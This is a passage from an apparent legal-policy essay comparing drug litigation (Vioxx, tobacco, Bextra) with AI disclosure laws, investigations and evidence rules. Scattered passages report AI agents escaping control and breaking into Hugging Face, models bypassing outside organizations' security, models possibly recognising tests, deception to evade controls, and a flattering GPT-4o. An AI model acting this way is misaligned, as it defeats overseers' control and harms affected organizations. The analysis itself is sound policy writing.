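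The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them. Then lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000, which showed that at least two authors had known about the heart attacks more than four months before publication. Merck replied that the heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. A defender of the company, responding to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, added that Merck had presented the later data at a public FDA hearing in February 2001. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false".

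By early 2001, the FDA and anyone who read its website could see that patients on Vioxx had had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. They couldn't tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as the article had suggested. VIGOR had no group taking a placebo (a dummy pill), which would have helped to settle the question. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Vioxx's label carried no warning about the finding until April 2002. That was nearly two years after the FDA received the results.

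The answer came from a trial in which Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, this time against a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other confirmed clotting problem, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. By then doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million people, according to Kravitz (2006) in *Author's Reply*.

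The lawsuits later gave outside researchers data from 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. Joseph Ross and colleagues combined the trials and found that the danger was visible by December 2000, when 21 of them were complete. By then, patients on Vioxx were about 2.2 times as likely as those on placebo to have died or had a clotting problem, HealthDay reports. Ross's team knew what to look for, and Merck's staff in 2000 may not have. But only Merck could have combined the trials at that point, nearly four years before it withdrew the drug.

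Documents from the lawsuits also raised doubts about the figures Merck had given the FDA. In April 2001 Merck's staff analysed two trials on people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems and counted 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. That July, Merck sent the FDA figures that counted deaths differently and showed a much smaller gap, 29 to 17. Merck's lawyer said the company had rebutted these allegations in court, and Merck said it later gave the FDA revised figures, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. Even a regulator that can demand every study may therefore have to redo the company's calculations.

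In November 2007, three years after Vioxx left the market, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the roughly 27,000 US injury suits over the drug, without admitting fault. It had won most of the cases that reached a jury, partly because nobody can prove that a particular heart attack came from a pill rather than from age or smoking. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues had estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement comes to about $35,000 to $55,000 per estimated case, which is probably much less than the harm.

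### What lawsuits found that regulators had missed

In *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007), Kesselheim and Avorn examined eight drugs, including Vioxx. They found that in each case, lawsuits or government investigations brought out new information about the drug's risks or its maker's conduct.

Sometimes the regulator had the information and kept it from the public. The FDA refused to approve the painkiller Bextra for acute pain, but at its maker's request it treated the safety data from those trials as a trade secret. Doctors could still prescribe Bextra for acute pain because it was approved for other uses, and many were likely to do so. After the consumer group Public Citizen sued, the FDA released most of the data. Public Citizen said the data showed that an FDA medical officer had found "an excess of serious adverse events including death". The drug left the market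 a year later.

In another case, New York's attorney general found that GlaxoSmithKline had not published trial data linking its antidepressant Paxil to a higher risk of suicide in adolescents. The company argued that federal law restricted what it could tell doctors about a use the FDA had not approved. It released the data after the state sued, and the FDA then warned doctors.

In a memo, a Bayer official came close to admitting the company's incentive not to look for problems. Bayer made Baycol, a cholesterol drug linked to 31 deaths, and had not processed all the reports of muscle damage it received. The official wrote that Bayer would have to give the FDA bad news if asked, but "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them".

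These eight cases can't show how often lawsuits uncover a danger, because Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that had already ended up in court. They also acknowledge that new trials and doctors' experience contributed to the changes that followed. Lawsuits can also do harm, as when suits based on bad science drove the morning-sickness drug Bendectin off the market, although it was probably safe.

It also matters who sues, because one person with a $2 million injury would have struggled to obtain any of this evidence alone. A national consumer group brought the case that produced the Bextra data, and a state government brought the one that produced the Paxil data. More than 8,000 people sued over Eli Lilly's antipsychotic Zyprexa, which could cause weight gain and diabetes. Their $690 million settlement in 2005 kept the documents secret, and the public saw some of them only because of other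 suits over the same drug.

### When approval protects the company

A company that has satisfied the FDA may argue that a jury should not second-guess the agency. If courts agree, an injured person loses her claim however good her evidence is. In the worked example, all 20 victims would have good evidence, but the developer would still expect to pay nothing.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most injury suits over medical devices approved after the FDA's strictest kind of review. Charles Riegel was having a blocked artery widened when a Medtronic balloon catheter, approved after such a review, burst inside the artery. Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices, and the Court held that most injury suits over a device approved this way would add such requirements.

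A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court reached the opposite result for medicines. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method that let the drug enter an artery. A Vermont jury awarded her more than $6 million because the label's warning was too weak. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label. The Court upheld the award because Congress had passed no similar bar for prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

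The FDA had taken Wyeth's side. In 2006 it declared that its labelling decisions should override nearly all state suits over drug safety. Kessler, who had run the agency for much of the 1990s, and Vladeck opposed this policy in *A Critical Examination of the FDA's Efforts to Preempt Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2007). The Court in *Wyeth* noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that companies knew more about their own products than the agency did. It added, in a passage Sharkey quotes, that "state tort suits uncover unknown drug hazards".

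Makers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it themselves, so in 2011 the Supreme Court barred most failure-to-warn suits against them. A patient's right to sue may therefore depend on whether the pharmacist gave her the brand-name drug or the generic. Brand-name companies can still escape a suit if the FDA would have rejected the warning. Since 2019, however, they have had to show that they fully informed the FDA of the danger, which gives them a reason to disclose what they know.

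### Tobacco: a product anyone could examine

Anyone could buy a pack of cigarettes, analyse the smoke and test it on animals. By 1950, researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public-health doctor, officially agreed in 1964. Yet of the more than 800 claims that smokers and their families had brought by 1994, juries decided only two in their favour, and appeals courts reversed both.

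Tobacco companies told juries that science had not proved that smoking caused disease, and that smokers knew the risks and had chosen to take them. These arguments were hard to reconcile, but a jury needed to accept only one. The companies also made the suits ruinously expensive for plaintiffs. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all its money.

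Rose Cipollone's family won one of the two verdicts, for $400,000, in 1988, but an appeals court overturned it. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal law requiring health warnings on cigarette packs barred claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings after 1969, but not claims of fraud. Her family then dropped the nine-year-old suit rather than pay for another trial. The warning label gave the companies some of the protection from lawsuits that FDA approval later gave Medtronic.

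In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The following month newspapers began reporting on thousands of pages of internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, which a paralegal named Merrell Williams had secretly copied. In one of them, from 1963, the company's general counsel had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

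States then sued the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Minnesota used discovery to obtain tens of millions of pages of company documents and settled in 1998 for more than $6 billion. Later that year the companies agreed to pay 46 other states about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep the documents open to the public. Individual smokers also began to win. In 1996 a Florida jury that had seen some of Brown & Williamson's papers awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, who had lung cancer.

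The documents were only part of the reason for the change. The companies couldn't tell a jury that the states had chosen the risk, as they could with smokers, and the states could afford to keep suing. But the public had known for 30 years that smoking was dangerous, and in that time the companies hadn't paid a single smoker. The documents added evidence that what the companies told their customers differed from what they knew. A smoker accused of choosing the risk could now answer that the companies had misled her about it for decades.

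Someone who can test a chatbot, or even download its weights, may prove that it is dangerous without learning anything about what the company knew, just as a scientist could with a cigarette. The findings could even help the developer. If researchers publish a test showing that a chatbot often gives bad medical advice, the developer may argue that later users knew the risk and relied on the chatbot anyway. It couldn't use that argument against someone who never used the chatbot, such as a woman whose stalker used it.

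### Treating AI models like medicines

Sharkey proposes regulating AI roughly as the United States regulates medicines, with a strict safety review before release and product liability afterwards. Even a good review misses some dangers, because trials include far fewer people than will use the product. The threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to keep looking for them after release, and the regulator can use what the company finds to tighten its requirements. Until a regulator exists, Sharkey argues, lawsuits could start producing the information it will need.

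The history of medicines supports much of this, but lawsuits can produce information slowly. Lawsuits over Paxil and Bextra brought out data while doctors were still prescribing the drugs. Those over Vioxx revealed a great deal about Merck, but they came too late to protect anyone from the drug. Developers replace AI models much faster than companies replace medicines, so many findings about a model would probably arrive after its developer had retired it.

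The review would help an injured person even if the regulator never refused a model. Adam Raine's parents can't tell whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o in long conversations before launch. If OpenAI had been required to file all its safety tests with a regulator first, the regulator would hold a dated list that OpenAI could not lose or add to later. Inspectors could also compare the reported results with the raw transcripts, as the FDA compares trial reports with medical records.

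Full approval is harder to apply to AI models. The FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, such as treating arthritis. People use the same chatbot to write software, ask about a rash and talk through a divorce, and the developer can't predict everything else they will try. A regulator could review the riskiest uses separately, but it couldn't easily limit people to the uses it had reviewed. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they judge whether the drug suits each patient, and nobody does that for a chatbot's users.

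Models also change too often for a review that takes 6 to 10 months. If every change needed approval, users would wait months for safety fixes. Under the rule that decided *Wyeth*, a drug company can add a warning at once and get the FDA's approval afterwards. Developers could likewise add safeguards immediately but wait for permission to loosen them. This would only partly solve the problem, because it isn't always clear in advance whether an update will strengthen or weaken safeguards, as OpenAI found with the overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

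The hardest problem is deciding what result would count as safe. The trial that ended sales of Vioxx was designed to study the bowel, but it revealed the heart attacks because doctors recorded every serious illness. A committee that didn't know who had taken the drug confirmed the clotting problems, and the researchers compared the figures for the two groups. Most AI tests measure only what the tester thought to ask about. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested.

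A regulator could order a trial that gave some volunteers a chatbot and others none, then compared all adverse events in the two groups. But if the harm took 18 months to appear, as it did with Vioxx, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The regulator would also have to choose what to compare the chatbot with, since it might look safe next to its predecessor but dangerous next to a phone call to a nurse. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen, which left people arguing over whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective.

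AI could be easier to monitor after release than medicines are. The FDA waits for somebody to suspect a drug and report it, while a developer with logs can search millions of conversations for dangerous answers. The developer still wouldn't know who had followed the advice and fallen ill. It also couldn't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies of its model, whereas Merck was able to stop selling Vioxx.

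Most of these difficulties concern deciding whether to approve a model, which requires a pass mark. A developer can file its test results before anyone has agreed on one, so filing would be a sensible first step, provided that it didn't also protect the developer from lawsuits. If Congress copied the device rule from *Riegel* while regulators still didn't know what to test for, a developer could pass a weak review and owe nothing to the people its model harmed. The drug rule from *Wyeth* would let those people use the filed results in court.

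## What public authorities can see of AI models

Drug companies must file all their safety tests with a regulator before releasing a drug, but no US law requires the same of AI developers. California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to disclose some information, and a federal arrangement gives the US government early access to some models. Much of this information goes to officials in confidence, so it helps an injured person only if the officials act on it or if some of it eventually reaches her.

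### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of those risks, including the results and how far it involved outside evaluators. It can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it left out and why, and keep the full version for five years.

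Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model also has to escape control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Bad medical advice that harms one person at a time doesn't qualify, however many people it harms. Adam Raine's parents could read everything the law requires OpenAI to publish and still not know whether the company tests its models in long conversations about suicide.

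Officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use inside the company. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's public-records law doesn't cover these reports, so journalists and injured people can't use it to get them. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents without naming the developers.

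SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt in the break-in. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

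Earlier drafts of California's law were stricter. An analysis for the Legislature lists late changes that limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the break-in, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

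SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer can't punish an employee who works on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the list of people she can report to doesn't include journalists, an injured person's lawyers or outside reviewers such as METR, so it's unclear whether the law would have protected the OpenAI researchers in their dispute over what they shared.

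Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty of at most $1 million per violation. However, the law's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer that follows its own framework can still face an injury suit, unlike the makers of approved medical devices after *Riegel*.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with that rating. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

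OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work by itself for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

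The second complaint came in September. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework that promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in two stages, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach, and the new one as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

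In February the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty or ruling.

The second complaint is stronger, because anyone can check it by looking for the tiers in the system cards. A small nonprofit could do this for almost nothing, unlike the review of Toyota's engine software. The first complaint depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods, and most of the evidence for that is OpenAI's own tests and its staff's opinions. In both cases, the Midas Project had to let the attorney general decide whether to sue.

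A developer also writes the framework that it can be punished for breaking. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. A developer therefore has the same reason to be vague in its framework as in its public safety claims. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) criticizes laws like SB 53 for letting the company whose conduct is in question decide which risks are tolerable. A developer can fully comply with such a framework and still release a dangerous model.

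Even if the attorney general proved a violation, that proof might not help an injured person much. In California, breaking a safety law generally counts as evidence of carelessness only if the injury is of the kind the law was meant to prevent. Proof of a violation could therefore help the victims of a huge cyberattack, but probably not someone harmed by taking two medicines together because a chatbot said it was safe.

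### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires published safety plans and transparency reports, and it sets the same revenue threshold for large developers.

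Under the RAISE Act, New York will get incident reports sooner than California does. The deadline is 72 hours, and large developers will pay fees to fund oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version dropped the whistleblower protection and the requirement for outside audits that earlier drafts included. The law firm Davis Polk explains that incident reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will enforce parts of the law alongside the attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Injured people can't sue under the act, according to a summary on Mondaq that predates the final amendment.

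The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers offer in the EU. Most of these developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give that documentation on request to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for incident reports of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

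The AI Office can also check what it receives, a power that SB 53 doesn't give to California's Office of Emergency Services. If a developer's documents don't show whether it has complied, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to hand over documents or gives misleading answers risks the same fine.

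Of these authorities, the AI Office therefore comes closest to what the FDA can do with medicines. If it wanted to know how a chatbot treats suicidal teenagers after weeks of conversation, it could ask for the developer's test records and try such conversations itself. But it must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a teenager's family might never see the results. The AI Act also does not give injured people a right to compensation, so they have to seek it under European liability law.

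OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office in Brussels. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the break-in was too minor to require a report under SB 53.

### Federal access before release

The US government relies on a looser arrangement. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto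 AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

Losing its two best models for 19 days probably cost Anthropic far more than the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53. A developer that saw this happen to a rival has a strong reason to cooperate with officials, even if the order calls cooperation voluntary. A government can therefore put pressure on a developer without an injured person, a lawsuit or a public finding.

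Outsiders learn very little from the government's testing of AI models. In November, *The Information* reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not release information about how the framework works. Without that information, customers can't tell what officials tested a model for or what result would make them object. They may assume that a model the government has seen is safe for medical questions, when officials may have tested only whether it could carry out cyberattacks.

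In the autumn, several developers also agreed with the White House to strengthen their internal oversight and accept independent audits. Duball describes this agreement as nonbinding in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and cites a *Semafor* report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version of the commitments. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies would still have to make them more specific.

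The table compares the four arrangements as of December 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) | Federal access (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since June 2026 |
| Who discloses | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500m revenue | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500m revenue | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Developers of top models, voluntarily |
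| What the public sees | Safety framework; report at each release | Safety plan; transparency reports | Summary of training data | Nothing required |
| What officials see | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Documents and model access on request; incident reports | The model |
| When | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Incidents within 72 hours | Incidents "without undue delay" | Up to 30 days before release |
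| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission | Nobody, though the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | None for declining |

SB 53 also lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. None of the four gives an injured person a claim of her own.

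### Investigative subpoenas

Authorities can also demand a developer's files when they suspect it has broken an ordinary law. An investigative subpoena orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions before the authority has charged or sued anyone. The company can ask a judge to narrow the demand, and the authority can ask a judge to enforce it. An injured person normally can't make similar demands until she sues.

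In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He alleged that ChatGPT had given the suspect in the Florida State University shooting advice on weapons, timing and where to attack. According to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), prosecutors sent OpenAI subpoenas for:

- its policies and staff training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others
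- information on how it cooperates with the police and reports crimes to them
- its public statements about the shooting

Investigators later widened the investigation to a killing at the University of South Florida, after learning that the accused man had also used ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

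The training materials could matter most to victims' families. If staff had instructions to call the police about certain threats, but saw such a threat and did nothing, a family would have good evidence of carelessness. If staff had no instructions, the family could argue that a careful company would have written some. But the family can't read what prosecutors receive while the investigation is still open. Florida's public-records law generally stops protecting such files once a criminal case is no longer active, though OpenAI could still argue that some of them contain trade secrets.

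In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding information about the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since gone beyond a letter, which a company can decline to answer. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

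Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Anyone relying on OpenAI's public reports would have known of at most about a third of the incidents.

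The subpoena had limits too. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI may have had legitimate objections to the demands. But if the lawyers' account is right, a private person would probably get no more than a state with its own investigators and lawyers got in six weeks.

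The suit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 for each violation of the unfair-competition law by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $400,000. The court could also count each misleading statement as a violation, which might make the total much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. A court order to stop the alleged violations could matter more to the company than the penalties.

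### When a regulator's knowledge helps other people

Suppose a law like SB 53 covered medical advice and required the developer in the worked example to report its risks to a regulator in confidence. Its 20 victims still have poor evidence, so none sues. The regulator has a one-in-four chance of discovering that the developer broke the law, and can fine it $1 million.

If the regulator keeps its findings secret, the developer expects to pay $250,000, far less than the $10 million that testing would cost. If the regulator publishes findings that give the victims good evidence, all 20 sue, and the developer faces $20 million in expected damages on top of the $1 million fine. With a 25 percent chance of discovery, its expected cost is then $5.25 million, which is still less than the cost of testing. The regulator would need about a 48 percent chance of discovering the violation before testing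 saved the developer money.

Secrecy matters less when the regulator can impose large fines. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion (another invented figure), the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, and even a 2 percent chance of paying it would justify the testing. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but a 17 percent chance of a fine a tenth as large would also be enough. The victims would receive nothing from the fine, so they would still need their own evidence to recover their losses.

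A regulator can also use confidential information to prevent harm. In Shavell's model, the regulator sets one standard for all companies because it can't tell which are the most dangerous. If it could see each developer's test results, it could demand more from the riskier developers without publishing anything. The AI Office has some power to do this, because the Commission can order a developer to reduce a particular risk. SB 53, by contrast, mostly holds each developer to the framework it wrote.

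Confidential filings might also make discovery in a lawsuit cheaper. SB 53 stops people from requesting the state's copy of a report, but it doesn't stop them from demanding the developer's copy in a lawsuit. Because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their internal risks, an injured person's lawyer can ask for those documents by name. The developer could still object that the summaries are irrelevant to the injury. That would be true of most injuries from chatbots, since the summaries cover only catastrophic risks.

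Facts can also become public when an authority sues. Bonta's complaint revealed that OpenAI had discussed the 80 incidents with him, so the families suing OpenAI can now ask for whatever the company sent him about them. A state's allegations don't prove anything in someone else's case, but a company's written admission to an attorney general could be strong evidence. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco companies made much more evidence public in the same way. If Bonta and OpenAI settled confidentially, others would benefit less from his suit.

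All of this assumes the regulator learns about the danger. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that doesn't monitor its agents has nothing to report. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the break-in days later from Hugging Face. If so, a duty to report known incidents would not have revealed the break-in any sooner.

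Regulators also need staff who can recognise a misleading answer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, supports the approach of California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims. But it concludes that the state still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. Hiring may be hard, because developers want the same experts and can usually pay them more. According to the report's notes on its contributors, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services since working on it, while two others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

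### The case for confidentiality

SB 53's drafters said they kept reports from the public because the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. Suppose a developer finds a way to make its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A report that let outsiders reproduce the problem would also let criminals reproduce it. Criminals who had already downloaded the weights could do so even after the developer fixed the problem. An account of how agents escaped from a testing area could also help a thief steal the weights of an unreleased model.

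Confidentiality may also make developers more candid and reduce their incentive to avoid testing. A regulator that can promise secrecy may hear about a problem while there is still time to fix it. OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 incidents to Bonta's office, far more than it had disclosed to the public, which is some evidence for this. But it did so during an investigation, and Bonta then published the number.

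The argument is weaker for information that would be useless to an attacker. Knowing that a company lost control of its agents 80 times, or that it never tested its chatbot in conversations longer than an hour, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but an injured person could use both facts. SB 53 reflects this distinction in its rule for published documents, which lets a developer redact only what it needs to protect and requires it to explain why. But the law keeps entire incident reports from the public, even after the developer has fixed the problem. Security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing the details, and California could do the same with incident reports.

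Public reports would also let more people look for mistakes. Transformer argues that outside experts can spot flaws in a developer's tests that even a well-intentioned company would miss. It quotes the researcher Peter Wildeford, who complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". A regulator can check these tests too, but with a small staff it will miss things that a university laboratory or a rival company might notice.

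The people harmed by an incident could learn about it even if the public doesn't. Duball reports that by 30 September 2026 OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations of misaligned activity by its models. These were organizations whose security the models had bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted. The organizations could then check their systems, add up their losses and decide whether to sue, without attackers learning how the models got in. SB 53 doesn't require such notices, so a developer can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services on time without telling the victims.

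## Legal rules for cases where the evidence is missing

Regulators keep much of what they learn confidential, so an injured person may reach the end of a lawsuit without knowing what the developer tested. She then loses, because the burden of proof is usually hers. Judges and lawmakers can instead shift some of the disadvantage of missing evidence to the developer. The table lists five rules that do this, from mildest to strongest.

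| Rule | What the injured person still has to prove | How the developer can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered disclosure | Her whole case, with the developer's files to help | Win on the evidence |
| Adverse inference from missing evidence | That the developer withheld or destroyed evidence, and the rest of her case | Hand the evidence over, then win on it |
| Inference of carelessness from the accident | That such accidents normally result from carelessness | Persuade the jury that it was careful |
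| Presumption of defect | Facts that the law accepts in place of a defect | Prove that the model was not defective |
| Strict liability without a defect | That the model caused the harm | Show that something else caused it |

The stronger rules may make a careful developer pay damages, and they may compensate the injured person without revealing how the company decided to release the model. Court-ordered disclosure largely avoids both problems. A careful developer still pays its lawyers but should win the case, and the other side can learn from the developer's files what the company knew at release. But US developers often resist disclosure successfully, and the other rules matter most in those cases.

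### When a company withholds or destroys evidence

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the side that failed to produce it. Suppose a judge orders a developer to give its tests on medical questions to the woman who took two medicines together, and the developer refuses. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the tests went badly, or can treat that as proven. The news publishers suing OpenAI have asked the court to treat certain facts as proven.

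US federal courts are more lenient when electronic records have been lost. Since 2015, a judge has had to find that the company meant to keep the records from the other side before telling the jury to assume they were unfavourable. This intent is hard to prove. In the Autopilot case, Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence of it, although Tesla had denied for years that it had data that was on its own servers.

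A company also has no duty to keep records for a lawsuit until it can reasonably expect one. A developer will normally face no adverse inference if it deletes all its test results after 90 days, before anyone complains, or if it never ran the tests.

This rule is unlikely to hurt a careful developer, which can avoid the inference by producing its records. The intent requirement protects it if an engineer accidentally wipes a disk. The second objection is more serious. A jury that infers the missing test results were bad still doesn't learn who read them or what those people decided to do. The public learns more when the developer hands over its records to avoid the inference.

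### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window. He couldn't say what the warehouse workers had done wrong. The court held that he didn't have to, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Gladys Escola won her case over the Coca-Cola bottle under the same rule, when most of the judges let the jury infer negligence from the explosion.

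A 1944 case from the same California court shows what the rule can and can't do. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke up with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say who had hurt him, and the doctors and nurses had little reason to tell him. The court ruled that a trial court could infer that all of them were negligent unless they could explain the injury. At the next trial, the staff testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused it, and the judge still found them liable. Ybarra received compensation without finding out how he was injured, and some of the people who had to pay had probably done nothing wrong.

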